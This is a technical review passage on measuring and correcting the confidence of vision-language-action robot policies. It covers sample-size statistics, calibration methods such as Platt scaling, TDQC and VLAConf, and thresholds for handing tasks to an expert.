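A KL penalty against the original policy should limit unwanted changes in behaviour. Godwin tried six penalty strengths, with three training runs for each. The table gives the average results on the 50 validation arrangements, where the unmodified model succeeded in 46% of attempts.

| KL coefficient | Task success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3% | 0.6301 |
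| 1.5 | 53.3% | 0.4761 |
| 5 | 48.0% | 0.5701 |
| 15 | 50.0% | 0.6297 |
| 50 | 54.7% | 0.5554 |
| 150 | 52.7% | 0.5655 |

A setting qualified if its average success was at least 42% and no run fell below 38%. All six qualified, so the selection rule ranked them by AUROC. The top two settings, with coefficients of 0 and 15, differed by 0.0004. The rule treated differences below 0.01 as ties and picked the smaller coefficient, which was 0.

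This is weak evidence against the penalty. If the penalty worked as intended, increasing it should move the results gradually back towards the original model's, but the table shows no such pattern. With 50 arrangements, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so much of the variation is probably noise. The rule also put little weight on task success, since it would have accepted a model that did 4 points worse than the original.

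All six versions had higher success rates than the unmodified model on validation. The selected version's rate was 11 points higher than the unmodified model's on validation but 3 points lower on the test arrangements.

### Whether task success really fell

The three adapted models completed 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 test arrangements, and the original completed 58. Across the validation and test arrangements combined, the original succeeded in 54% of attempts and the adapted models in about 56%. The validation results are less trustworthy because they were used to help select the model, but with them included, the data don't clearly show that the training lowered task success.

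A much larger test could settle this. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, give a formula for the number of trials needed to compare two robots. For one attempt per starting arrangement, with separate arrangements for each policy, it becomes

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

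where $p$ is the average success rate and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The usual choices are a 5% significance level, for which $z_{1-\alpha/2}=1.96$, and 80% power, for which $z_{1-\beta}=0.84$. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of this size if it exists. With success rates of 58% and 55%, $p$ is 0.565 and $\delta$ is 0.03:

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.246}{0.0009} \approx 4{,}300$$

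That is 4,300 attempts for each policy. Larger differences take far fewer attempts to detect. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 356 attempts per policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. With 100 attempts per policy, this kind of test would reliably detect only drops of about 20 percentage points or more.

Running both policies from the same arrangements reduces the number. Some arrangements are harder than others, and as Gläßer and colleagues explain, this difficulty cancels out when both robots face the same ones. The standard method is McNemar's test, which looks only at the arrangements where one policy succeeds and the other fails. If $d$ is the share of such disagreements, the formula in *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robot action models on a physical arm, gives the number of pairs as

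$$N \approx \frac{\bigl(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{d}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\bigr)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a three-point drop takes about 870 pairs if the two policies' outcomes differ on 10% of arrangements, and about 2,180 if they differ on 25%. If the outcomes were unrelated, they would differ on about 49% of arrangements, and the test would again need about 4,300 pairs.

CalVLA already has paired data, because every version ran on the same 100 arrangements, but Godwin doesn't report how many outcomes changed. The worst run completed five fewer tasks than the original. The evidence of harm would be strongest if exactly five outcomes changed, all from success to failure. Even then, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.0625, so none of the three runs could show a significant drop on its own.

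The three runs share the same arrangements, so combining them doesn't triple the evidence. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), which also compares a robot policy with and without an intervention, warns that treating repeats on one arrangement as independent can make p-values too small, so it groups repeats by arrangement when estimating uncertainty. Even the smallest adequate test would need more than the 500 standard arrangements in LIBERO-10, and more than three training runs.

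Testers could run fewer attempts by checking the results as they come in. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test that adapts the number of attempts to how difficult the comparison is. This helps most when one policy is clearly better. A three-point difference would still take many attempts to detect, far more than robot experiments typically use. *PhAIL* reviews 13 recent papers on robot action models and finds that 10 to 20 attempts per condition is most common.

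### The cost of collecting failures

CalVLA's training set contained plenty of failures, 188 in total, because OpenVLA failed in about half of its LIBERO-10 attempts. Failures take longer to collect when the policy is better. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would need about 3,760 attempts to produce as many, which would take about 125 hours at two minutes per attempt, including resetting the scene.

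Godwin notes that some failures on a physical robot may also damage the hardware or create hazards. In *PhAIL*, operators had to stop the weakest of four models for safety in 12% to 19% of attempts, depending on which of the benchmark's figures is used. Stopping the robot early is sensible, but it may cut off the part of the attempt that would have shown the failure most clearly.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* that people often fail while steering robots to record demonstrations, and that researchers usually discard these attempts. Their method uses the failed attempts to train a planner that predicts which steps will succeed. Using such recordings for CalVLA would take less work than collecting the policy's own failures, but they would be an imperfect substitute because a person's mistakes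 may differ from the policy's.

A video model can also generate failures. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) take the motion from a recorded failure, insert it into a recording of a successful attempt, and have the model generate what the camera would have seen. They tested this on a two-armed robot that moves industrial reels. A failure detector trained on 66 real recordings found 28 of the 36 failures in new recordings. Adding 75 generated clips to the training data raised that to 33 and reduced false alarms from 5 to 0 in the 41 attempts without failures.

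Those results are preliminary and concern a separate detector. CalVLA could in principle also use generated images, since its loss needs only an observation and the outcome of the attempt. But the transferred motion does not always cause the intended failure. In six of the 75 clips, something else went wrong, so people or programs still have to check the labels. Godwin similarly recommends checking simulated failures against real observations.

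A policy that starts out weak can be trained on a physical robot using the robot's own failures. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, raised a Franka arm's success from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts. They relabelled each failed attempt with what the robot had actually done, such as putting the wrong object in the bowl. Relabelling makes failures useful for learning actions, but confidence training needs the original label, because the robot still failed to do what the user asked.

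### Other ways to train a policy's confidence

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, also train a robot model's token probabilities, but only on demonstrations. Their method, TokenPB, adds a second training objective to a flow-matching model. One part of the model generates continuous motions, while the vision-language part learns to predict a tokenised version of the demonstrated motion. At run time, the model proposes 16 motions and executes the one whose tokens have the highest average log-probability.

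With one of the tested models, the additional objective raised LIBERO success from 91.9% to 93.2% even when the robot generated only one motion. Choosing among 16 motions raised it to 96.8%. Successful attempts also had higher scores than failed ones. Training a confidence signal therefore doesn't have to reduce task success. TokenPB has an advantage over CalVLA in this respect, because its token probabilities score the motions but don't generate them.

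However, like other confidence scores learned from demonstrations, TokenPB's score favours the most common demonstrated action over the best one, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe AsyncVLA, which trains an extra component to rate confidence in each action token and regenerates parts of the action when needed.

Rewarding confidence directly is riskier. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) uses a reward called self-certainty, which is zero when all actions are equally likely and grows as the policy concentrates its probability on a few. On its own, this reward would be higher for a confident failure than for a success with less certain actions.

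Failure data can also be used to train a policy's actions instead of its confidence. *Failing Forward* (2026) trains one action generator on successful behaviour and another on failures, then steers the robot away from motions the second would produce. If this works, the robot fails less often, but an operator still has no estimate of how likely the current attempt is to succeed.

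## Correcting confidence without changing the robot's actions

Researchers can correct a robot's overconfidence with a separate calculation, without fine-tuning its policy. The robot makes the same movements as before, so the correction can't lower its task success rate unless someone uses the corrected confidence to decide when to stop it. Fine-tuning is worth its risks only if it works better than this method.

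In simulation, such corrections have reduced calibration error with little overhead, and some also help tell failures from successes during an attempt. But most need labelled attempts by the same policy in similar conditions and must be refitted after the policy changes.

### Platt scaling

A calibrator is a small function that turns a raw score into a calibrated confidence. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

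$$g(c) = \sigma(\alpha c + \beta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ means running the policy on a set of tasks, recording the raw confidence and outcome of each attempt, and choosing the values that make those outcomes most probable.

OpenVLA completed 53.2% of its LIBERO-10 attempts, with an average confidence of probably about 0.91. If confidence were unrelated to success, the best curve would be flat, with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta \approx 0.13$, and every attempt would get a confidence of 0.53. This would remove the overconfidence without helping to identify failures. Even if confidence is related to success, a single curve with a positive $\alpha$ keeps the attempts in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change.

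Because calibration error differs between the dimensions of a movement, Zollo and Zemel fit a separate curve for each dimension and average the results:

$$\tilde c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sigma\Bigl(\alpha_d \max_k p^{(d)}_{t,k} + \beta_d\Bigr)$$

They tested this on MolmoAct and three versions of OpenVLA, using the Spatial and Goal suites. In each of 1,000 random splits, they fitted the curves on 100 attempts and measured calibration on the other 400. Separate curves consistently gave a lower ECE than a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases. This is a relative reduction, so one of that size would lower an ECE of 0.05 to about 0.04.

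Averaging the corrected values can introduce a new error, though. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time, and two dimensions each independently predict the outcome with 80% accuracy. When both predict success, each curve gives 0.8 and so does their average, but the true chance of success is about 0.94. Fitting one more curve to the average would help correct this.

### Averaging over rephrased instructions

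Zollo and Zemel's other method needs no labelled attempts. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewords the instruction 20 ways without changing its meaning, and the robot model computes a confidence for each version. The method reports the average. The robot still acts on the original instruction and discards the movements computed for the reworded ones.

The table compares the original confidence with the average. The last column gives the Brier score if the confidence always equaled the success rate.

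| Model and suite | ECE, original | ECE, averaged | Brier, original | Brier, averaged | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
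| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.120 |

The roughly 40% reductions in ECE come from OpenVLA on Spatial and Object. The other three models hardly changed. OpenVLA's Brier score fell by only 3% to 4%, and it beat the constant only on Object, by about 0.001. The method therefore seems to correct OpenVLA's overall confidence more than it helps identify individual failures.

Zollo and Zemel attribute the improvement to averaging out noise from word choice. Unfamiliar wording may instead lower OpenVLA's confidence in general, which would help any overconfident model. Rephrasing the instructions also often changed the robot's movements. Depending on the suite, OpenVLA's first arm movement exactly matched its movement under the original instruction for only 10% to 43% of the rephrased ones, although its gripper command agreed more than 99% of the time. The average therefore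 partly reflects confidence in movements the robot never makes.

The extra queries also take time. *VLAConf* measured 713 milliseconds per confidence estimate with this method, compared with 65 for ordinary token probabilities. Running the queries in parallel could reduce the delay.

### Learning to predict success during an attempt

A robot that has already dropped the bottle needs a different confidence from one that is about to pick it up. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore score a success predictor $f$ at every step. With $h_t$ for everything the robot has seen and done up to step $t$, the sequential Brier score is

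$$\text{BS}_{\text{seq}}(f,t) = E\bigl[(f(h_t) - Y)^2\bigr]$$

where the average is over attempts by the policy. As with the Brier penalty in RLCR, the best prediction is the true chance of success, here given the history so far. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove a more general version for predicting total reward, where the best prediction is the reward collected so far plus the reward the policy can expect from that point on. When the only reward is 1 for success at the end, this is the policy's value function and equals its chance of success.

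Reinforcement learning researchers already have methods for estimating value functions. The simplest trains every prediction towards the final outcome of the attempt. Temporal-difference learning trains each prediction towards the next one, and only the last prediction towards the outcome $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(f_\theta(h_t) - f_{\theta^-}(h_{t+1})\bigr)^2 + \bigl(f_\theta(h_T)-y\bigr)^2$$

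Here $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the predictor's weights, refreshed only occasionally to keep the targets fairly steady. Over many training updates, information about the outcome spreads back to earlier steps.

Suppose the robot once approaches a mug from an unusual side, grasps it normally and then fails. In 100 other attempts with a normal grasp, it succeeded 80 times. Training on final outcomes would pull the prediction for the unusual approach towards 0, because the only example failed. Temporal-difference learning would pull it towards 0.8, because the approach led to a normal grasp. The estimate near 0.8 is usually better, unless the approach causes a later problem that the predictor can't detect from the history.

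### Results on simulated and recorded robot attempts

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested their method, TDQC, with two kinds of input. One version uses only the policy's action or token probabilities (for OpenVLA, the ten highest in each dimension). The other uses the policy's internal features, as the earlier failure detector SAFE does. Godwin's linear readout, which CalVLA did not clearly beat, also uses OpenVLA's internal features.

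Each of 21 random splits of LIBERO-10 used seven tasks to train the predictor and the other three to test it. The table gives Brier scores on the unseen tasks for recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps. "Ordinary" means training with the final outcome as the target. The constant is again the overall success rate.

| Policy and robot | Constant | Probabilities, ordinary | Probabilities, TDQC | Features, ordinary | Features, TDQC |
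|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.250 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.085 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.146 | n/a | n/a | 0.172 | 0.097 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.248 | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.288 | 0.215 |

(This UniVLA is a different model from the one of the same name that Zollo and Zemel tested.)

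TDQC had a lower Brier score than ordinary training in 10 of the 11 comparisons. It also scored better than the constant in every case except with UniVLA, whereas ordinary training scored worse than the constant in six cases. The poor UniVLA result may be due to the training loss, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe weighting so that successes and failures count equally. This weighting pulls uncertain predictions towards 0.5, which is much too low for a policy that succeeds 90.6% of the time.

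The ranking of attempts improved less consistently. With internal features, AUROC on unseen tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.83 for π0 and from 0.57 to 0.68 for the Franka arm, but fell from 0.69 to 0.65 for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. AUROC stayed at about 0.72 to 0.73 with OpenVLA's action probabilities.

The results for physical robots come from other researchers' published recordings of 532 attempts on the WidowX arm and 780 on the Franka, so they don't show how the predictor would work as a live monitor. The Franka recordings also contain 30 successes and 30 failures for every task by design. If a robot in use succeeded 80% of the time, and its successes and failures looked like those in the recordings, a prediction of 0.5 would correspond to an actual 80% chance of success. The predictor would therefore be underconfident until someone recalibrated it.

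The predictor doesn't transfer well between robots either. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained it on OpenVLA's LIBERO-10 attempts and applied it to the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.413. A predictor trained on WidowX attempts had an AUROC of 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.192.

### Using the predictor to choose actions

A success predictor can also help a robot succeed more often. At each step, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had OpenVLA propose ten actions, simulated one step ahead for each, and executed the one with the highest predicted chance of success. On three LIBERO-10 tasks that the predictor had not seen in training, average success reached 55%, compared with 50% when they used a predictor trained on final outcomes.

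The paper gives the gain as 15% in its introduction and 13% in its results section, and it is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The unmodified policy succeeded in 40% to 42% of attempts if they are percentage points, or about 48% to 49% if they are relative increases.

Searching only when the predictor indicated trouble cut the extra computation by almost half but slightly lowered task success. The method isn't ready for physical robots, because it needs a simulator or a learned model that can predict each action's effect.

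Choosing the action with the highest predicted success changes the robot's behaviour even though the policy's weights stay the same, so the predictor may become miscalibrated. Its predictions reflect how often the original policy succeeds, but the robot succeeds more often when it chooses actions this way. Picking the highest of ten predictions also tends to select one that is too high by chance. If all ten actions had a true success rate of 0.5 and the predictions had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest prediction would average about 0.65.

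### Confidence for flow-matching models

Flow-matching models such as π0.5 have no token probabilities to correct, so *VLAConf* computes a confidence score from their internal features. It uses a coin-flip network to measure how often similar situations occurred in successful demonstrations.

The network learns to predict, from the model's features, a random list of +1s and −1s assigned to each step of each demonstration. If a situation occurred only once, the network can memorise its list, and the average squared value of its predictions is 1. If a situation occurred 100 times with 100 different lists, the best prediction is the average of those lists. Its entries are all close to zero, and their average squared value is about 0.01. In general, the average squared value is about $1/n$ after $n$ occurrences, so a high value means that the situation is rare in the demonstrations.

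The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign when the robot should be lifting something. VLAConf then takes either the average or the maximum of the scores so far and fits a Platt curve on labelled attempts.

For π0.5, the developers fitted the curve on 50 attempts from each of the Spatial, Object and Goal suites and tested it on 450 from each. The table shows the results halfway through each attempt.

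| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression on the features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

VLAConf separates failures from successes well here, but the halfway point again tends to come later in failed attempts, so a network given the step number could recognise a failure from that alone. An unusually long attempt does suggest failure, but this sign appears only after most successful attempts have finished.

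Other results fit this explanation. With OpenVLA-OFT, adding the step number lowered the Brier score at the halfway point from 0.166 to 0.107. Before the first movement, when the step number is always the same, adding it lowered the score only from 0.169 to 0.161. Always predicting each suite's success rate would have scored 0.163. Stopping all attempts at the same step would make the comparison fairer. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues do this by measuring AUROC only up to the length of each task's shortest attempt.

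*VLAConf* also reports 151 attempts on a physical Franka arm. The robot put a cup on a table in 48 of 50 attempts, put a toy duck in a cooker in 43 of 53, and folded a towel in 24 of 48. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Predicting each task's overall success rate for every attempt would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. This comparison favors the constant predictions because they are calculated from the test results, but the physical trials still give little evidence that the method can identify individual failures outside simulation.

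### Handing over to an expert

One experiment tested whether VLAConf's confidence is useful in practice by letting a stronger policy help π0.5 on 300 LIBERO-Goal attempts. When the confidence was low, the stronger policy took over for up to four chunks of actions and then returned control. Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of attempts. The table gives the success rate with help in roughly 10%, 20% and 30% of attempts. DeepSVDD is another measure of similarity to successful demonstrations.

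| Trigger for help | About 10% | About 20% | About 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAConf | 94.7% | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| DeepSVDD | 93.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Fixed time | 91.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Random | 89.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

With VLAConf, 30 handovers produced 18 more successes. VLAConf's advantage over DeepSVDD is within the margin of error.

More help did not always lead to more success. When the expert helped in about 30% of attempts, VLAConf did worse than the fixed-time trigger. When the expert helped in every attempt, the success rate was 92.3%, compared with 97.7% when the expert worked alone, so switching control in the middle of a task may cause some of the failures.

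The experiment is also easier than real use. The developers first recorded each attempt from start to finish without help, then selected the ones with the highest risk scores. They acknowledge that an operator could not do this live, because the operator would have to decide whether to interrupt an attempt before seeing how it ends.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, estimate how poorly the training demonstrations cover a situation. Their method needs no labelled successes or failures. It compares the policy's internal features $z$ for the current observation with the features $Z$ of the training observations:

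$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,\bigl(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I\bigr)^{-1}k(Z,z)$$

Here $k$ measures similarity, from 1 for identical features to nearly 0 for very different ones. The matrix $K_{ZZ}$ contains the similarities between training observations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single training observation, the score is $1 - k^2/(1+\lambda)$. It is almost 0 if the new observation is identical to the training one, about 0.75 if their similarity is 0.5, and close to 1 if they are very different.

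A common alternative is to train several policies and measure how much they disagree. On LIBERO-10, Keller and colleagues found that their scores performed about as well as disagreement between two policies when ranking tasks by failure rate, choosing new demonstrations and deciding when to refer a situation to a stronger policy. The scores were also up to about 50 times faster to calculate. But the researchers found that a score does well on these tests mainly by identifying which tasks have good training coverage. Differences between attempts at the same task were hard to assess because chance variation during execution often affected the outcome.

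They therefore made controlled changes to the camera images, instructions or robot state. Their scores detected most of these changes at least as well as disagreement between policies did. Separate scores for each input could show which one was unfamiliar, so an operator would know whether to check the camera or reword the instruction. Scores calculated after the model combines its inputs could also detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar inputs, such as a known instruction and a known scene that had never appeared together.

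One of the scores was also better than disagreement between policies at choosing which attempts at the same task to hand over to a stronger policy. That policy had trained on the kinds of changes in the test, so the benefit depends on having a helper that can handle the new conditions.

The score measures how familiar a scene looks, not the probability of success. A robot may still drop a familiar but slippery bottle 40% of the time, and a new tablecloth may look unfamiliar without making a grasp harder. Turning the score into a confidence would require fitting a calibrator on labelled attempts.

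### When a calibrator becomes unreliable

The number of labelled failures matters more than the number of attempts. If a policy succeeds 91% of the time, 50 calibration attempts will contain only about four or five failures. The standard error of the overall success rate is then about 4 percentage points, and estimates of which situations are riskier are even less certain.

Changed conditions are a bigger problem. π0.5's success rate fell from 91% on the standard tasks to 16% when researchers moved the camera in LIBERO-Plus. A calibrator that still reported about 0.91 would be overconfident by about 0.75. *VLAConf* reports good average results on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro, two modified versions of the benchmark, but only after fitting a new Platt curve for each changed suite. These results show that the underlying score can remain useful, but they don't show that the old probabilities stay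 correct.

Fitting a new calibration curve doesn't always help. With semantic changes in LIBERO-Pro, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, and VLAConf's ECE and Brier score during execution were both 0.034, matching the 3.4% failure rate. A confidence of almost 1 on every attempt, including the failures, would produce these scores. A calibration set with very few failures could cause such uniformly high confidence.

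Fine-tuning the policy also makes its calibrator out of date, because it can change how often the robot succeeds and the features or token probabilities the calibrator uses. Keller and colleagues recompute the training features and refit their score whenever they retrain the policy, but most other methods here need new labelled attempts.

A designer can fine-tune the policy first and then fit a calibrator. To test whether fine-tuning makes confidence more accurate, researchers should compare the fine-tuned policy with the original policy plus a calibrator fitted to as many labelled attempts as the fine-tuning used. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the labels rather than from changing the policy.

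### When to act and when to hand over

Correcting a confidence cannot reduce task success by itself, but stopping a robot can. The right threshold depends on the consequences. Suppose success is worth $V$, failure costs $L$, and handing the task over is worth $H$. If the chance of success is $p$, acting has an expected value of

$$pV - (1-p)L$$

which is at least $H$ when

$$p \ge \frac{L+H}{V+L}$$

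If success is worth $V = 1$, failure loses $L = 4$ and handing over is worth $H = 0$, the robot should act only if its chance of success is at least 0.8. An overconfident robot that reports 0.9 but succeeds 60% of the time would act, at an expected value of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 4 = -1$. An underconfident robot that reports 0.7 but succeeds 90% of the time would hand over and give up an expected value of $0.9 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$.

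If a person can easily complete the task, $H$ might be 0.5, and the threshold rises to 0.9. If nobody is available and stopping causes a delay, so that $H$ is −0.5, the threshold falls to 0.7. Standard LIBERO scoring corresponds to $L = 0$ and $H = 0$, which puts the threshold at zero, so a robot can never raise its LIBERO score by stopping.

The earlier example of a robot that completes 60 of 100 tasks shows the threshold's effect. The robot completes 45 of the 50 easier tasks and 15 of the 50 harder ones. The table uses $V = 1$, $L = 4$ and $H = 0$.

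| Reported confidence | Tasks attempted | Success among attempted tasks | Success among all tasks | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on easier tasks, 0.95 on harder ones | 100 | 60% | 60% | −100 |
| 0.6 on every task | 0 | n/a | 0% | 0 |
| 0.9 on easier tasks, 0.3 on harder ones | 50 | 90% | 45% | 25 |

With the confidence in the bottom row, the robot succeeds in 90% of the tasks it attempts but completes fewer tasks overall (45%). Reporting only the 90% would make the robot look better at the tasks, when it has only become better at choosing them, and reporting only the 45% would make the system look worse despite the 35 failures it avoids. If a person then completes 95% of the tasks the robot hands over, together they complete 92.5% of all tasks. The confidence in the middle row is also perfectly calibrated, but the robot never attempts a task because its confidence doesn't distinguish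 easier tasks from harder ones.

Designers who prefer to limit false alarms directly can use conformal prediction, as Francis-Meretzki and colleagues do. Their method uses predictions from earlier successful attempts to set a stopping threshold for each step. If new attempts come from the same conditions as the earlier ones, the method guarantees a chosen probability, such as 90%, that a successful attempt will run from start to finish without a false alarm.

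For a robot that would complete 80 of 100 tasks, this means interrupting at most 8 of those 80 on average, so it would still complete at least 72 without help. The guarantee doesn't cover how many of the 20 failures the alarm catches. Even an alarm that never sounds would satisfy the guarantee, so the number of failures caught has to be measured in tests.
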